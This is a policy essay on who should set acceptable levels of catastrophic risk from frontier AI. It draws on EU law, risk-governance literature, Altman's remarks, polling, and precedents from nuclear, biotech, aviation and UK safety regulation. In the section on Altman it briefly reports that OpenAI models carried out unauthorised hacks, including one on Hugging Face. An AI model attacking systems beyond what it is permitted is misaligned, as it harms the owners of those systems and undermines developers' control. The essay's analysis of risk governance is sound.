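The interim argument depends on the premise that no public body has both the expertise to judge catastrophic risk and the legal authority to enforce a limit. The claim that no body has the authority has been false since 2 August 2026. The Commission can reject a company's justification for accepting a risk, request that the company withdraw the model, and fine a company that refuses. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, as the Code itself states.

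The full premise, which requires expertise as well as legal power, is harder to refute. The AI Office can appoint independent experts, but it has yet to show that it can evaluate a frontier model as well as UK AISI can. A developer can still argue that the EU has the authority but not enough expertise, and that much of the expertise is in Britain, which lacks the authority. That argument is narrower than the claim that developers decide because nobody else legally can. An obvious remedy would be for the two bodies to work together.

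A better defence for developers is that the Commission can remove a model only from the EU market, and catastrophic harm doesn't stay in one market. If half the groups in the biological weapon example were in Europe, and a withdrawal cut all of them off from the model, the added risk would fall by half, but a group elsewhere could still release an agent that spread to Europe. But a developer that wanted to keep its European customers might add the required safeguards everywhere instead of maintaining a separate version, and the EU's decision would then protect people outside Europe too.

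Anthropic signed the Code and sells its models in Europe, so a public body there can already overrule its judgement of acceptable risk. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, he asked for outside evaluators and for permission to coordinate on safety without breaching competition law. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, objected that Europe had already put much of this into law and that Amodei didn't mention it. Amodei was mainly concerned with the United States, however, and the objection doesn't show that European law is sufficient.

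The EU has not chosen the level. The Act as adopted in 2024 allowed the Commission to write common rules if it found the Code inadequate, but in August 2025 the Commission judged the Code adequate, including the parts that let companies define their own criteria. European and American developers therefore still make the first decision about risk, and the Commission decides whether to challenge it. If it does, it will have to explain why the remaining risk was too high, and other developers could treat that explanation as a limit.

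## Does choosing an acceptable risk require technical expertise?

If the European Commission rejected a developer's judgement, it would have to say how large the remaining risk was and why people should not bear it. Engineers and biologists can estimate the size of the risk, but they aren't trained to decide how much danger other people should live with. The interim argument treats these two tasks as one. Its premise is that whoever sets the level must be a technical expert, which would make developers, who employ many of the experts, the next best choice after a competent public body.

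### Estimating a risk and deciding to bear it

In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the physicist Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, called a question "trans-scientific" if it looks like a question of fact but science cannot answer it. One of his examples was the effect of low-level radiation. Experiments at high doses suggested that 150 millirems, close to the yearly dose that American rules then allowed near a nuclear plant, would raise the mutation rate in mice by half a percent. Confirming such a small effect directly, at the 95% confidence level, would have required about 8 billion mice.

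Another example was a catastrophic reactor accident. Engineers could combine the failure rates of individual parts to estimate a probability of perhaps 1 in 10 million per reactor per year, but they couldn't prove that they had thought of every way a reactor might fail. Checking the estimate by observation would require running 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years to see, on average, one accident.

Weinberg also included questions about what is valuable. Scientists could establish that more sunlight causes more skin cancer, and could partly work out how the exhaust from a planned supersonic airliner would affect the ozone layer. But whether to build the airliner depended on ethical and aesthetic values, and Weinberg concluded that where people disagree about those, the decision has to be political. He wanted scientists to make clear where science ends, and complained that they often seemed reluctant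 to do so.

A letter in reply, printed in *Minerva* under the same title, accepted the distinction but separated questions that science can never answer from those it can't answer yet. In the earlier biological weapon example, nobody yet knows how much a model raises *s*, the chance that a novice group succeeds, but a large enough trial could measure it. No trial can show whether people should accept a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 of them. Developers who ask the public to wait for an expert body therefore have a point about measuring *s*, but waiting might never settle what level of risk is acceptable.

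Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for a different reason in *Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (1980), a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They argued that people choose between options rather than accepting risks in isolation, so no single number can express the acceptable risk for a society. A 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster might be reasonable for a model that greatly speeds up cancer research, but not if a safer version with most of the same benefits would be ready in six months.

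Fischhoff and colleagues compared three ways of choosing an acceptable risk: leaving it to technical experts, copying risk levels that society has accepted in the past, and calculating the best option with a formal method such as cost-benefit analysis. They found that none was reliable and that each tended to favour particular interests and solutions. Choosing among them was therefore political, because each method implies who should be in charge and which consequences count. Under the interim argument, technical experts make the decision, and developers can't defend that method on technical grounds alone.

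Even a simple calculation involves a choice about values. Suppose one model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people, and another carries a 1 in 10 million chance of an event that kills a million. Each adds 0.1 expected deaths per year. Someone who cares only about expected deaths would treat the two models alike, while someone who most wants to avoid huge disasters would object more to the second. According to Koessler and colleagues, the Dutch nuclear industry uses the more cautious rule, under which an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely. A biologist has no special authority to say which rule is right.

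Neither Weinberg nor Fischhoff thought facts and values separate cleanly. People's values affect which facts they look for, and new facts change what they care about. Developers could reply that someone who doesn't understand the models will misjudge what is at stake. This is a reasonable argument for keeping experts involved throughout, but it also counts against letting them decide alone. If a developer's estimates already depend on its values, for instance in which disasters it chooses to model, then outsiders need a say in the estimates as well as in the risk limit.

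### What can go wrong when non-experts choose the number

A legislature that set a limit without technical help could easily pick one that nobody can measure. With a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 per year, the developer in the worked example has to detect a rise in *s* from 0.2% to 1.2%. At the usual statistical standards (a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), a direct trial would need about 1,100 novices with the model and as many without it. If the legislature chose 1 in 100,000 because it sounded safer, the trial would have to detect a rise to 0.3%, which takes about 39,000 people in each group. At 1 in a million, it would take more than 3 million in each group. Developers would then have to rely on indirect evidence, as Weinberg's radiation scientists did, and it would be hard to prove that a developer had broken the limit.

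A limit can also be too easy to meet. If lawmakers counted only harm within 12 months of a model's release, they would miss many biological attacks, because, as Koessler and colleagues point out, developing a weapon may take several years. And if the limit applied to each model separately, a company with ten models could expose the public to ten times the stated risk without breaking the rule.

Other mistakes would make the limit far too strict. In the worked example, the risk of a mass-casualty attack is 1 in 50,000 per year without any AI. If a legislature capped the total risk at 1 in 100,000, the existing risk would exceed the cap before the developer released anything, and a strict court might have to ban even a harmless model. Koessler and colleagues recommend limiting the added risk instead, but note that someone must still decide whether to measure it against a world without AI or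 one that already contains the model's competitors.

These are good reasons for a decision-maker to take technical advice, but they don't show that the adviser should make the decision. Advisers could turn the technical work into a set of options like the one below. It uses the model from the worked example that raises *s* to 5.2%, and the relevant event is an attack that kills at least 1,000 people.

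| Added risk tolerated per year | Chance of at least one such event in 50 years at that level | Share of added successes that safeguards must prevent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 20 | None |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 200 | 80% |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 2,000 | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 20,000 | 99.8% |

The advisers would also say which sets of safeguards exist and what each costs. If nobody knew how to prevent more than 98% of the added successes, choosing the last row would mean keeping the model off the market for now. A member of parliament could weigh those options without knowing how a filter works. The advisers could still steer the choice by leaving out an option or a danger, so hearing from advisers who disagree would help.

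The numbers in such a table would also be very uncertain. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, warn that estimates for rare or new catastrophes may give a broad range rather than a clear line. They recommend that many kinds of participants deliberate to set "good, not perfect" thresholds with a margin of safety. If the true risk could be ten times the estimate, a legislature that wanted to stay below 1 in 10,000 could require an estimate below 1 in 100,000. The size of the margin again depends partly on how cautious people want to be.

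Non-experts can also improve the decision. Fischhoff and colleagues argued that specialists may have an incomplete view of a new and complicated hazard, and that other people may have important information about it. For example, a hospital manager may know better than a machine learning researcher how quickly a city's wards would fill during an outbreak.

Weinberg thought that public debate had made American reactors safer. Soviet engineers faced much less public scrutiny, and until shortly before he wrote, they had built pressurised water reactors without containment shells. He acknowledged that an influential American committee of safety experts might explain the difference. He also accepted that public discussion could make unlikely dangers sound likely or force a decision before the scientific debate had finished. His example is therefore only weak evidence that laypeople improve safety,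 but it counts against the idea that they just hinder it.

### Developers as the next best choice

If setting the level isn't mainly a technical task, developers' expertise doesn't make them the obvious substitute for a regulator. Koessler and colleagues favour regulators for their legitimacy and incentives. A developer's models can harm people who have no share in its profits and no say in its decisions, so the developer tends to tolerate more risk than those people would. A regulator answers to a wider public, at least in a democracy, and doesn't lose revenue when it delays a release.

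Koessler and colleagues want companies to set risk thresholds without waiting for regulators, writing that "ideally regulators, but at least companies" should define them. A company that writes down its limit in advance will find it harder to decide afterwards that whatever it measured was acceptable. Because risk estimates are so unreliable, Koessler and colleagues want the limit to inform decisions and help set capability thresholds, but not to be the only basis for each release decision.

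This argument supports a company's duty to choose a risk level more than a right to have its choice prevail. A company that is going to release models anyway should at least state how much risk it accepts, just as a driver on a road without a speed limit should still choose a safe speed. But that doesn't mean the driver's choice should override that of the people who live along the road. Koessler and colleagues compare companies only with regulators, so they leave open whether someone else would choose better than a company until a competent regulator exists.

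Developers also have a conflict of interest when they both set the risk tolerance and estimate the risk. Suppose a developer sets its tolerance at 1 in 10,000 per year, then estimates a new model's risk at 3 in 10,000. It can improve the safeguards, lower the estimate or raise the tolerance. Improving the safeguards may take months, while either of the other two could be done in a single meeting. If an outside body fixed the tolerance, the developer could no longer raise it, but would have a stronger reason to lower the estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest having regulators verify the estimates, or asking different assessors about different steps so that nobody can easily aim for a convenient total.

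Experts appear fairly open to limits that come from outside the company. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 specialists to rate 27 measures. Under one measure, a third party would set clear red lines, and a model's development or deployment would stop immediately if the model crossed them. Between 51% and 78% agreed that this would effectively reduce risk, depending on which of four areas they were rating, such as weapons of mass destruction or disruption of critical sectors. Agreement ranged from 62% to 87% for third-party audits before deployment and from 70% to 91% for reporting safety incidents.

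Uuk and colleagues also found that 97% of respondents considered third-party red lines technically feasible, but this figure includes everyone who didn't indicate otherwise. Only 7.9% of the sample, or about six people, worked in industry, where doubts might be more common. Uuk and colleagues also assumed that the measures would be legally required, well executed and overseen by competent regulators. The survey therefore offers moderate support for outside limits in general, but little evidence about a period without a competent regulator.

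### Companies that take on public roles

Long before frontier AI, business ethicists were arguing about companies that fill gaps left by governments. Andreas Scherer and Guido Palazzo defended such companies in an influential paper, *The New Political Role of Business in a Globalized World* (2011). They observed that global companies often operate where states are unable or unwilling to regulate, and that some provide health care or education, protect human rights or help to write industry standards. These companies act politically whether or not they intend to. Scherer and Palazzo thought companies could do so legitimately if they deliberated openly with the people they affect, instead of merely announcing good intentions. One of their models was the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber and gives environmental, social and commercial members equal weight in its votes.

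Developers could similarly describe their safety frameworks as standards they wrote because governments had not. But they have mostly skipped the deliberation on which Scherer and Palazzo's defence depends, since Stelling and colleagues found almost no outside guidance behind the developers' risk tolerances. A company that opens a clinic in a region without one also reduces an existing danger, and patients can usually refuse to use it, whereas a frontier developer creates a danger and decides how much of it other people must bear, without their being able to opt out.

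Waheed Hussain and Jeffrey Moriarty criticised the defence more fundamentally in *Accountable to Whom?* (2018). They argued that a company in a democracy should be answerable to the public's reasoning about how it ought to behave. If the company joins the body that does this reasoning, it becomes a supervisor of public policy when it should be supervised itself. More discussion doesn't solve this, because the company still doesn't represent any public. Hussain and Moriarty would exclude businesses from policymaking and leave it to organisations that genuinely represent the people affected.

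Under their objection, developers may give evidence about what their models can do and carry out a limit that someone else has set, but they may not vote on the limit. Scherer and Palazzo could answer that representative organisations are scarce too, and that a campaign group may speak for very few people. This is a real difficulty when the risk is global. Still, the lack of a perfectly representative body doesn't make a company representative, and a body that speaks for some of the people at risk would be better than one that speaks mainly for shareholders.

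### Altman's "bad things"

Sam Altman gave a clear example of a developer's judgement about acceptable risk in October 2026. Asked on Politico's podcast *Decoded* how OpenAI's view of new AI rules differed from Anthropic's, he replied that "the world should accept some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits and people's agency. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman says the world must accept AI's 'bad things'*, reports that Altman would not trade those benefits for a guarantee of no major hacks, no scams and no misuse, because he expects people to do "orders of magnitude" more good than bad with AI. He also argued that severely restricting access could itself go badly wrong by shutting people out of power over their own future.

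Altman said he would accept "bounded risks" and risks "that we understand", but not "the really catastrophic risk". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* that Altman also counted a serious loss of control to AI among the risks the world should not accept. Critics who quote only his remark about bad things therefore make his position sound more reckless than it is. Almost every society accepts some harm from useful technologies such as cars, and a policy of preventing every scam would be very restrictive.

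Altman forecasts that people will do far more good than bad with AI, and as the head of a company with detailed records of how people use its models, he has some relevant evidence. He also makes a value judgement that the world *should* accept the bad for the sake of the good. He is entitled to that opinion, but it has unusual force because OpenAI can act on it by releasing a model.

The exception is also unclear. If Altman meant that the world should accept no chance of catastrophe, OpenAI could not release any model that might cause one. If he meant that the chance should be small, he would need to say how small. Requiring a risk to be "bounded" doesn't help much either, because the boundary between bad and catastrophic is partly a matter of definition. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* counts losses of $1 billion from one incident as severe harm. The White House estimated that the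 2017 NotPetya cyberattack caused about $10 billion in damage. A hack of that size could be both one of the bad things Altman would accept and one of the severe harms OpenAI says it will keep within acceptable levels.

Even the word "understand" may rule out more risks than Altman intended. He gave the interview after a summer in which OpenAI's models carried out unauthorised hacks, including one on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If developers can't yet predict when their models will attack real systems, they don't fully understand that risk, and by Altman's test the world perhaps shouldn't accept it.

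His emphasis on agency also suggests that the public should control the risk level, because people who deserve a say over their own future presumably also deserve a say over how much risk of losing it to accept.

### What the public would accept

Austin (2026) responds in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that nobody elected Altman to make this choice and that most people would not make the trade. Austin cites a *Wall Street Journal* poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction so that safeguards could be introduced. In a Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

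These results are good evidence that Americans want more outside control than they have. The Quinnipiac question is the most informative of the three because it mentions a downside. The question about a pause is harder to interpret because it combined AI development with data centre construction, which people may oppose over electricity prices or noise.

None of these questions measures how much catastrophic risk people would accept. Someone who supports safety standards could consider 1 in 1,000 per year tolerable or 1 in a million too high, and many people have probably never thought about it. Fischhoff and colleagues warned that people may not have settled preferences on new and complicated issues, so a question's wording can strongly affect their answers. Austin therefore has good grounds for claiming that the public hasn't consented to Altman's trade, but weaker grounds for claiming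 to know that it would refuse.

People's use of AI is very weak evidence of how much catastrophic risk they accept from it, though developers might argue that using it amounts to consent. Some regulators do infer acceptable risks from what people accept in ordinary activities such as driving. But a driver bears much of the danger and could reduce it by driving less, whereas someone who stops using a chatbot remains just as exposed to a pandemic that another user causes.

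### The terms of a legitimate stopgap

Campos and colleagues would let developers set the risk tolerance for now, on conditions such as writing it down and consulting the public. A developer that wanted its authority to count as temporary would have to do more than meet these conditions.

The developer would publish a risk level that outsiders could apply, specifying the severity of harm, the probability, the period and whether the figure covers one model or all of them. It would also publish its reasons, such as the benefits it expected and who would receive them, so that people who disagree could say where. Outside reviewers would check the estimate and the reasoning, and the developer could not choose reviewers likely to agree with it.

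The arrangement would also need an end date, but this would achieve little if the developer could renew its own authority. One remedy would be to tighten the limit automatically. For example, a developer could set its tolerance at 1 in 10,000 for a year and commit to cutting it to 1 in 100,000 if no public body had approved or replaced the figure by then. The developer would then have a reason to want a public decision, whereas at present it loses nothing from delay.

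Finally, the developer would defer to any lawful public decision on the risk level, even one by a body it considered less expert. It could argue against the decision or appeal to a court, but it would comply in the meantime. Without this condition, the developer could extend the interim period indefinitely by declaring the new body not yet competent.

No developer meets all these terms. Anthropic's Risk Reports include reasons and some outside review, but don't include a probability or an end date. OpenAI's June blueprint would not require developers to defer to CAISI. In his remark, Altman did not specify a risk level or who would later take over setting it, though it would be unfair to expect a complete policy from an interview.

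Austin argues that legitimate governance must be representative as well as transparent and accountable. A developer could meet every term and still not represent the people who bear the risk, because publishing a number only makes it more transparent and deferring to a public body only makes it more accountable.

### Provisional levels without an expert regulator

A legislature is the most obvious alternative. It has the authority to bind every developer in its territory, and voters can remove its members. California's legislature already specified in SB 53 how severe a harm must be to count as catastrophic, without waiting for an agency that could test models. It could have set a provisional limit on the probability of such a harm in the same way, with an expiry date and a duty to consult technical advisers before renewing the limit.

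Legislators may avoid setting a limit on catastrophic risk because opponents could easily attack a published number of tolerable deaths. Legislatures are also slow, and companies can lobby them. But even a rough legal limit would constrain a developer that now chooses its own, and the legislature could correct it as evidence accumulated.

Before a competent public body exists, a citizens' panel could recommend an acceptable level of risk. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly brought together 99 randomly chosen members and a chair, who spent five weekends on abortion law between 2016 and 2017, heard from experts and advocates, and recommended changes. Voters approved a constitutional change in 2018. A similar panel on AI could study options like those in the table above and make a recommendation within months. Its members would have time to form considered views, which respondents to a telephone poll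 don't have. However, its organisers would have considerable influence over how the question was framed, and an Irish or American panel would not represent people elsewhere who faced the same danger. The panel could not enforce its recommendation, although a developer could adopt it immediately.

Licensed private regulators could supply technical skill more quickly than a new agency. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments require companies to buy oversight from private regulators that the government licenses. The government would set the outcomes that these regulators must achieve, and the regulators would compete to find good methods. The government would still have to choose the acceptable level of risk, but it would need much less technical knowledge to do that than to test the models itself.

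The industry is building a similar-looking body without public oversight. Austin says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they will fund, to coordinate pre-release testing and incident reporting. The companies say they modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which supervises American stockbrokers. But that body answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency that must approve its rules. The new authority has no such overseer, so if it set a common risk tolerance, the developers would still be choosing it collectively.

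## How did other hazardous technologies get a public limit?

Several industries worked with dangerous technologies before any regulator understood them, so their history is a test of the interim argument. In most of the cases below, public bodies gained authority over decisions about risk before they had expertise, sometimes decades before. If a public body must become expert before it can take over these decisions, expertise should usually have come first.

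| Technology | Who set the limit at first | When a public body took over | What prompted it | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, US | A public agency that also promoted the industry | 1954; a separate regulator in 1975; numerical goals in 1986 | Private reactors, then distrust of the agency, then Three Mile Island | Authority |
| Recombinant DNA, US | The scientists doing the research | 1976, for federally funded work | The scientists' own warning | Expertise |
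| Aviation, US | Manufacturers and operators | 1926; a numerical limit by the early 1980s | Accidents, and an industry that wanted public confidence | Authority |
| Major industrial hazards, UK | Companies, inspectors and courts | 1974; numerical limits from 1988 | A reform of safety law, then a planning inquiry into a reactor | Authority |
| Medicines, US | Manufacturers | 1938; stronger powers in 1962 | A mass poisoning, then thalidomide | Authority |
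| Steamboat boilers, US | Owners and engineers | 1838; effective rules in 1852 | Explosions | Expertise |

### Nuclear power under a promoter

American nuclear power began as a government monopoly. In 1954 Congress opened it to private companies under the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). Walker (2000) explains in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946-1999* that the new law made the AEC responsible for both encouraging the industry and protecting the public from it. The law required "adequate protection" of health and safety, but Congress left the AEC to decide what that meant, so a public body had the power to set the risk tolerance from the start.

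The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had little knowledge on which to base a limit. Few power reactors existed, and engineers had no method for calculating the probability of a serious accident. AEC staff judged each application separately, using pessimistic assumptions about certain accidents. In 1956 the chairman of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the AEC's panel of outside experts, told Congress that deciding whether a hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment".

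The AEC's duty to promote the industry affected that judgement. In January 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder, an advanced type of reactor, within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The advisory committee found too little information to be sure it could run safely there. While AEC staff were still reviewing the application, the chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress he planned to attend the groundbreaking. The commissioners granted a conditional permit in August by three to one. One of the majority, Harold Vance, admitted that they would not ordinarily grant a permit without reasonable assurance of safety, but feared that waiting would delay a very important programme. American officials also worried that the Soviet Union would overtake them in civilian nuclear power.

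The dispute led Congress to consider a separate safety regulator. Its staff advised against one, mainly because qualified people would be hard to recruit for purely regulatory work, and Congress waited another 17 years before creating one. The staff's reason is very close to the interim argument's premise about expertise. Meanwhile, the AEC remained short of regulatory staff. Walker reports that between 1965 and 1970 its regulatory staff grew by about 50% while its licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600%.

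The AEC's two roles came into open conflict over emergency cooling. If a large pipe broke and a reactor lost its cooling water, a backup system was supposed to flood the core before it melted. In small-scale tests in 1970 and 1971, about 90% of the emergency water flowed out through the break without reaching the core. The test equipment differed from a real reactor in important ways, so the results didn't prove that real backup systems would fail. But the AEC tried to keep the results from the public and from the congressional committee that oversaw the agency. It had also moved money from safety research on existing reactor types to developing fast breeder reactors.

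By 1974, supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that different agencies should promote and regulate it, according to *Our History* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). On 11 October 1974, President Ford signed the law that split the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The NRC opened on 19 January 1975, alongside a separate agency for energy research (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*).

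The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) licensed and inspected reactors for two decades while learning how they worked, and it sometimes demanded more than the industry wanted. Its record suggests that a regulator doesn't have to wait for expertise. But the record also shows that giving a decision to a public body doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because an agency that has to make an industry succeed may tolerate nearly as much risk as the industry would.

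### How the NRC arrived at a number

The Reactor Safety Study introduced a method for calculating reactor risk in October 1975, 21 years after Congress had granted the authority to regulate. It combined the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators into probabilities for whole accidents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* notes that before then, regulators had not directly asked how safe was safe enough or quantified the risk they were accepting. Today's AI developers similarly accept risks without stating their size.

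The new method led to a limit only after an accident. On 28 March 1979, about half the core of one reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. The plant did not release large amounts of dangerous radiation, but seven weeks later the advisory committee recommended that the NRC consider numerical safety goals. A presidential commission also wanted the NRC to explain its safety philosophy better.

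The advisory committee produced a set of trial goals in 1980. Although its members were technical experts, it described choosing limits as a mainly social and political task. One proposal gave extra weight to large accidents by raising the number of early deaths in each accident to the power of 1.2. An accident that killed 1,000 people would count as about 4,000 deaths, while 1,000 accidents that each killed one person would count as 1,000.

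The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, suggested that a plant should add no more than 1 in 100,000 per year to the risk of death for the person most exposed to it. Chauncey Starr of the utility-funded Electric Power Research Institute proposed an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 and a design target of 1 in 100 million. He argued that companies would often want more safety than the public demanded, to protect their investment. After two public workshops, a draft for comment and a two-year trial, the NRC adopted its final goals in August 1986.

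The general goal was that a nuclear plant should add no significant risk to the life and health of the people around it. The NRC made this measurable in two ways. For an average person living within a mile of the site boundary, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from other causes.

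For someone living half a mile away, the calculation goes like this:

| | Prompt death | Fatal cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk from all other causes of that kind | About 1 in 2,000 | About 1 in 500 |
| Share that the plant may add | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Limit on the plant's yearly contribution | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 500,000 |

If this person lived there for 50 years, the plant could add at most about 1 in 40,000 to their chance of dying promptly in an accident, compared with roughly 1 in 40 from other accidents. An engineer can turn the limit into a requirement for the reactor. Suppose a large, sudden release of radiation would have a 1 in 20 chance of killing an average person living within a mile. The plant meets the first goal if such releases happen no more than once in 100,000 years, since 1 in 100,000 multiplied by 1 in 20 is 1 in 2 million a year.

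The two limits together allow a risk of about 1 in 400,000 per year. The trade association's figure was four times as high, and Starr's upper limit was 40 times as high, though his design target was far stricter. Many industry commenters had wanted 1% instead of 0.1%. The regulator and the industry had much the same engineering evidence, so they disagreed largely about how much risk a neighbour should have to bear.

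A developer could not simply copy the 0.1% rule, because it limits the risk to each person, which works for a hazard that mostly affects people nearby. If an AI model added a 1 in 2 million annual risk of prompt death for everyone on Earth, about 4,000 people would be expected to die each year. An AI system with a 1 in 2,000 chance each year of killing eight million people at random would create the same risk for each person, and so would meet the rule exactly. A tolerance for global hazards therefore also needs to limit the size of the disaster. The advisory committee's extra weight for large accidents would have partly done this.

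The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also points out that its 1986 goals were a policy statement rather than a regulation, although they influenced later regulatory decisions. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1995) still described its general approach as deterministic, meaning that it specified the accidents a plant must withstand without relying on their probabilities. White (2024), in *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, recounts that the commissioners rejected a staff plan to make the goals a licensing requirement for advanced reactors. The replacement draft would have let each applicant propose its own measure of risk and show that it met that measure.

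That draft superficially resembles the EU's Code of Practice, under which AI developers define their own risk tiers. But a reactor company would have to persuade the NRC before operating, while an AI developer can release a model in Europe without prior approval. The NRC could also refuse a licence on other grounds, such as a weak containment building. American regulators controlled nuclear risk for decades without a binding limit on the probability of disaster, so the lack of an agreed number is a poor reason to deny a public body authority over AI.

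### Limits that scientists set first

The history of radiation protection better supports the interim argument. In 1934 a committee of American professional societies and makers of X-ray equipment recommended the country's first numerical limit on exposure, 0.1 roentgen per day. The limit had no legal authority and was based on fragmentary evidence. By 1948 the committee's successor had decided to halve the limit for workers, because atomic energy programmes were growing and many more people were working with radiation. The Atomic Energy Commission adopted the successor committee's limits for workers in rules that took effect in 1957, and set a limit one-tenth as high for the public.

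For 23 years, private experts supplied a provisional limit, and a public body adopted it when the law allowed. Manufacturers had seats on the first committee, but it published a figure that outsiders could apply, and its successor later tightened that figure. The committee also spoke for a whole profession, while each frontier developer sets the limit for its own products. Developers would have to publish a common figure before citing this precedent.

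Molecular biologists went further in the 1970s. They had learned to join DNA from one organism to the DNA of another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and spread cancer. In July 1974 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone the most worrying kinds of experiment. They also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee and prepare guidelines.

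Scientists largely observed the moratorium. In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to end it. They agreed to match the strength of containment to the estimated danger of each experiment, and to keep postponing a few that seemed too dangerous for any laboratory. The NIH turned this agreement into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice to sealed laboratories, and three levels of biological containment, which relied on bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

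The middle level of biological containment required that no more than 1 in 100 million of the bacteria be able to maintain the inserted DNA under conditions like those outside the laboratory. When the scientists at Asilomar called for weakened bacteria, nobody had a suitable strain. Their call led Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, and his colleagues to spend more than a year breeding one.

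The Asilomar guidelines limited something that a laboratory could count. Nobody at Asilomar could calculate the probability of an epidemic, and the guidelines didn't require them to. A similar rule for AI might limit how often a model helps trained testers with the critical steps in making a weapon. The probability of a catastrophe would remain uncertain, but developers would have a target that outsiders could check.

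The scientists had expertise before the government had a policy, and they handed over the decision within two years. This was easier than it would be for AI companies. The moratorium covered a small number of experiments and lasted for months, and few of the people involved stood to lose revenue. Most of them also depended on the NIH for money, so it could enforce its guidelines by withdrawing grants. It couldn't do this to companies that paid for their own research. Those companies followed the guidelines voluntarily, and Congress debated several bills to bind them but passed none. The NIH also had a milder version of the AEC's conflict of interest, since it funded the research it was supervising.

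In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a review board of residents, none of whom worked in the field. After months of hearings, the board recommended letting the work proceed with a few safeguards beyond those of the NIH, and the council made them law in 1977. This supports the earlier suggestion that a citizens' panel can make a usable decision about a technical hazard. The NIH began relaxing its own rules in the late 1970s, after experiments suggested that the scientists had overestimated the danger.

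### Aviation's one in a billion

The US government began to certify aircraft and license pilots under the Air Commerce Act of 1926. Many in the industry had asked for regulation, because frequent crashes frightened passengers and investors. For decades, inspectors relied on rules about design, strength and maintenance. By the early 1980s, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had added a separate limit of one occurrence per billion flight hours for each kind of failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely.

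Regulators derived this figure from experience. Past records suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe-related causes. About a tenth of those, or one per 10 million hours, resulted from failures in the aircraft's systems. Regulators then assumed that an airliner had about 100 possible system failures that could be catastrophic, and divided that rate equally among them, which allowed each failure once per billion hours.

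The limit began as a judgement that new aircraft should be no worse than existing ones, and its exact value depends on a rough guess that there are 100 ways to fail. Manufacturers cannot test it directly before an aircraft enters service, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need more than 300 years to accumulate a billion hours. They instead calculate the rate from parts they can test. If a control system fails once in 100,000 hours and an independent backup fails once in 10,000, both should fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. But if a maintenance error could disable both together once in 10 million hours, the true rate would be about 100 times the limit.

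Even a well-established limit works only if someone checks how the manufacturer applies it. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after faulty sensor readings triggered software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had classified a malfunction of that software as less than catastrophic, so the one-in-a-billion limit did not apply to it. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. An AI developer that both estimates a model's danger and decides which threshold applies has the same opportunity to avoid a limit by classifying a problem as less serious.

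### Britain's tolerability limits

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has published the most direct official answers to how much industrial risk is too much. Parliament created the HSE in 1974 and gave it powers over almost every workplace. In 1987 the inspector who had led the planning inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station recommended that the HSE publish its views on tolerable risk, and it did so in 1988.

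The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) considers a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 intolerable for workers in nearly all circumstances, and above 1 in 10,000 intolerable for members of the public on whom the risk is imposed. Below about 1 in a million, it considers the risk broadly acceptable. Between these levels, a company must reduce the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. A company that keeps the risk below the upper limit can therefore still break the law by omitting a cheap precaution.

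In 2001 the HSE added a suggested limit for disasters at a single major industrial site. The risk would be intolerable if the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people exceeded 1 in 5,000 per year. Extending this limit to the earlier example of a biological weapon attack that kills at least 1,000 people requires a value judgment about how much less likely a larger disaster must be. If twenty times as many deaths must be twenty times less likely, the limit becomes 1 in 100,000 per year. Under the stricter Dutch rule described earlier, it becomes 1 in 2 million. The developer's invented tolerance of 1 in 10,000 exceeds both limits.

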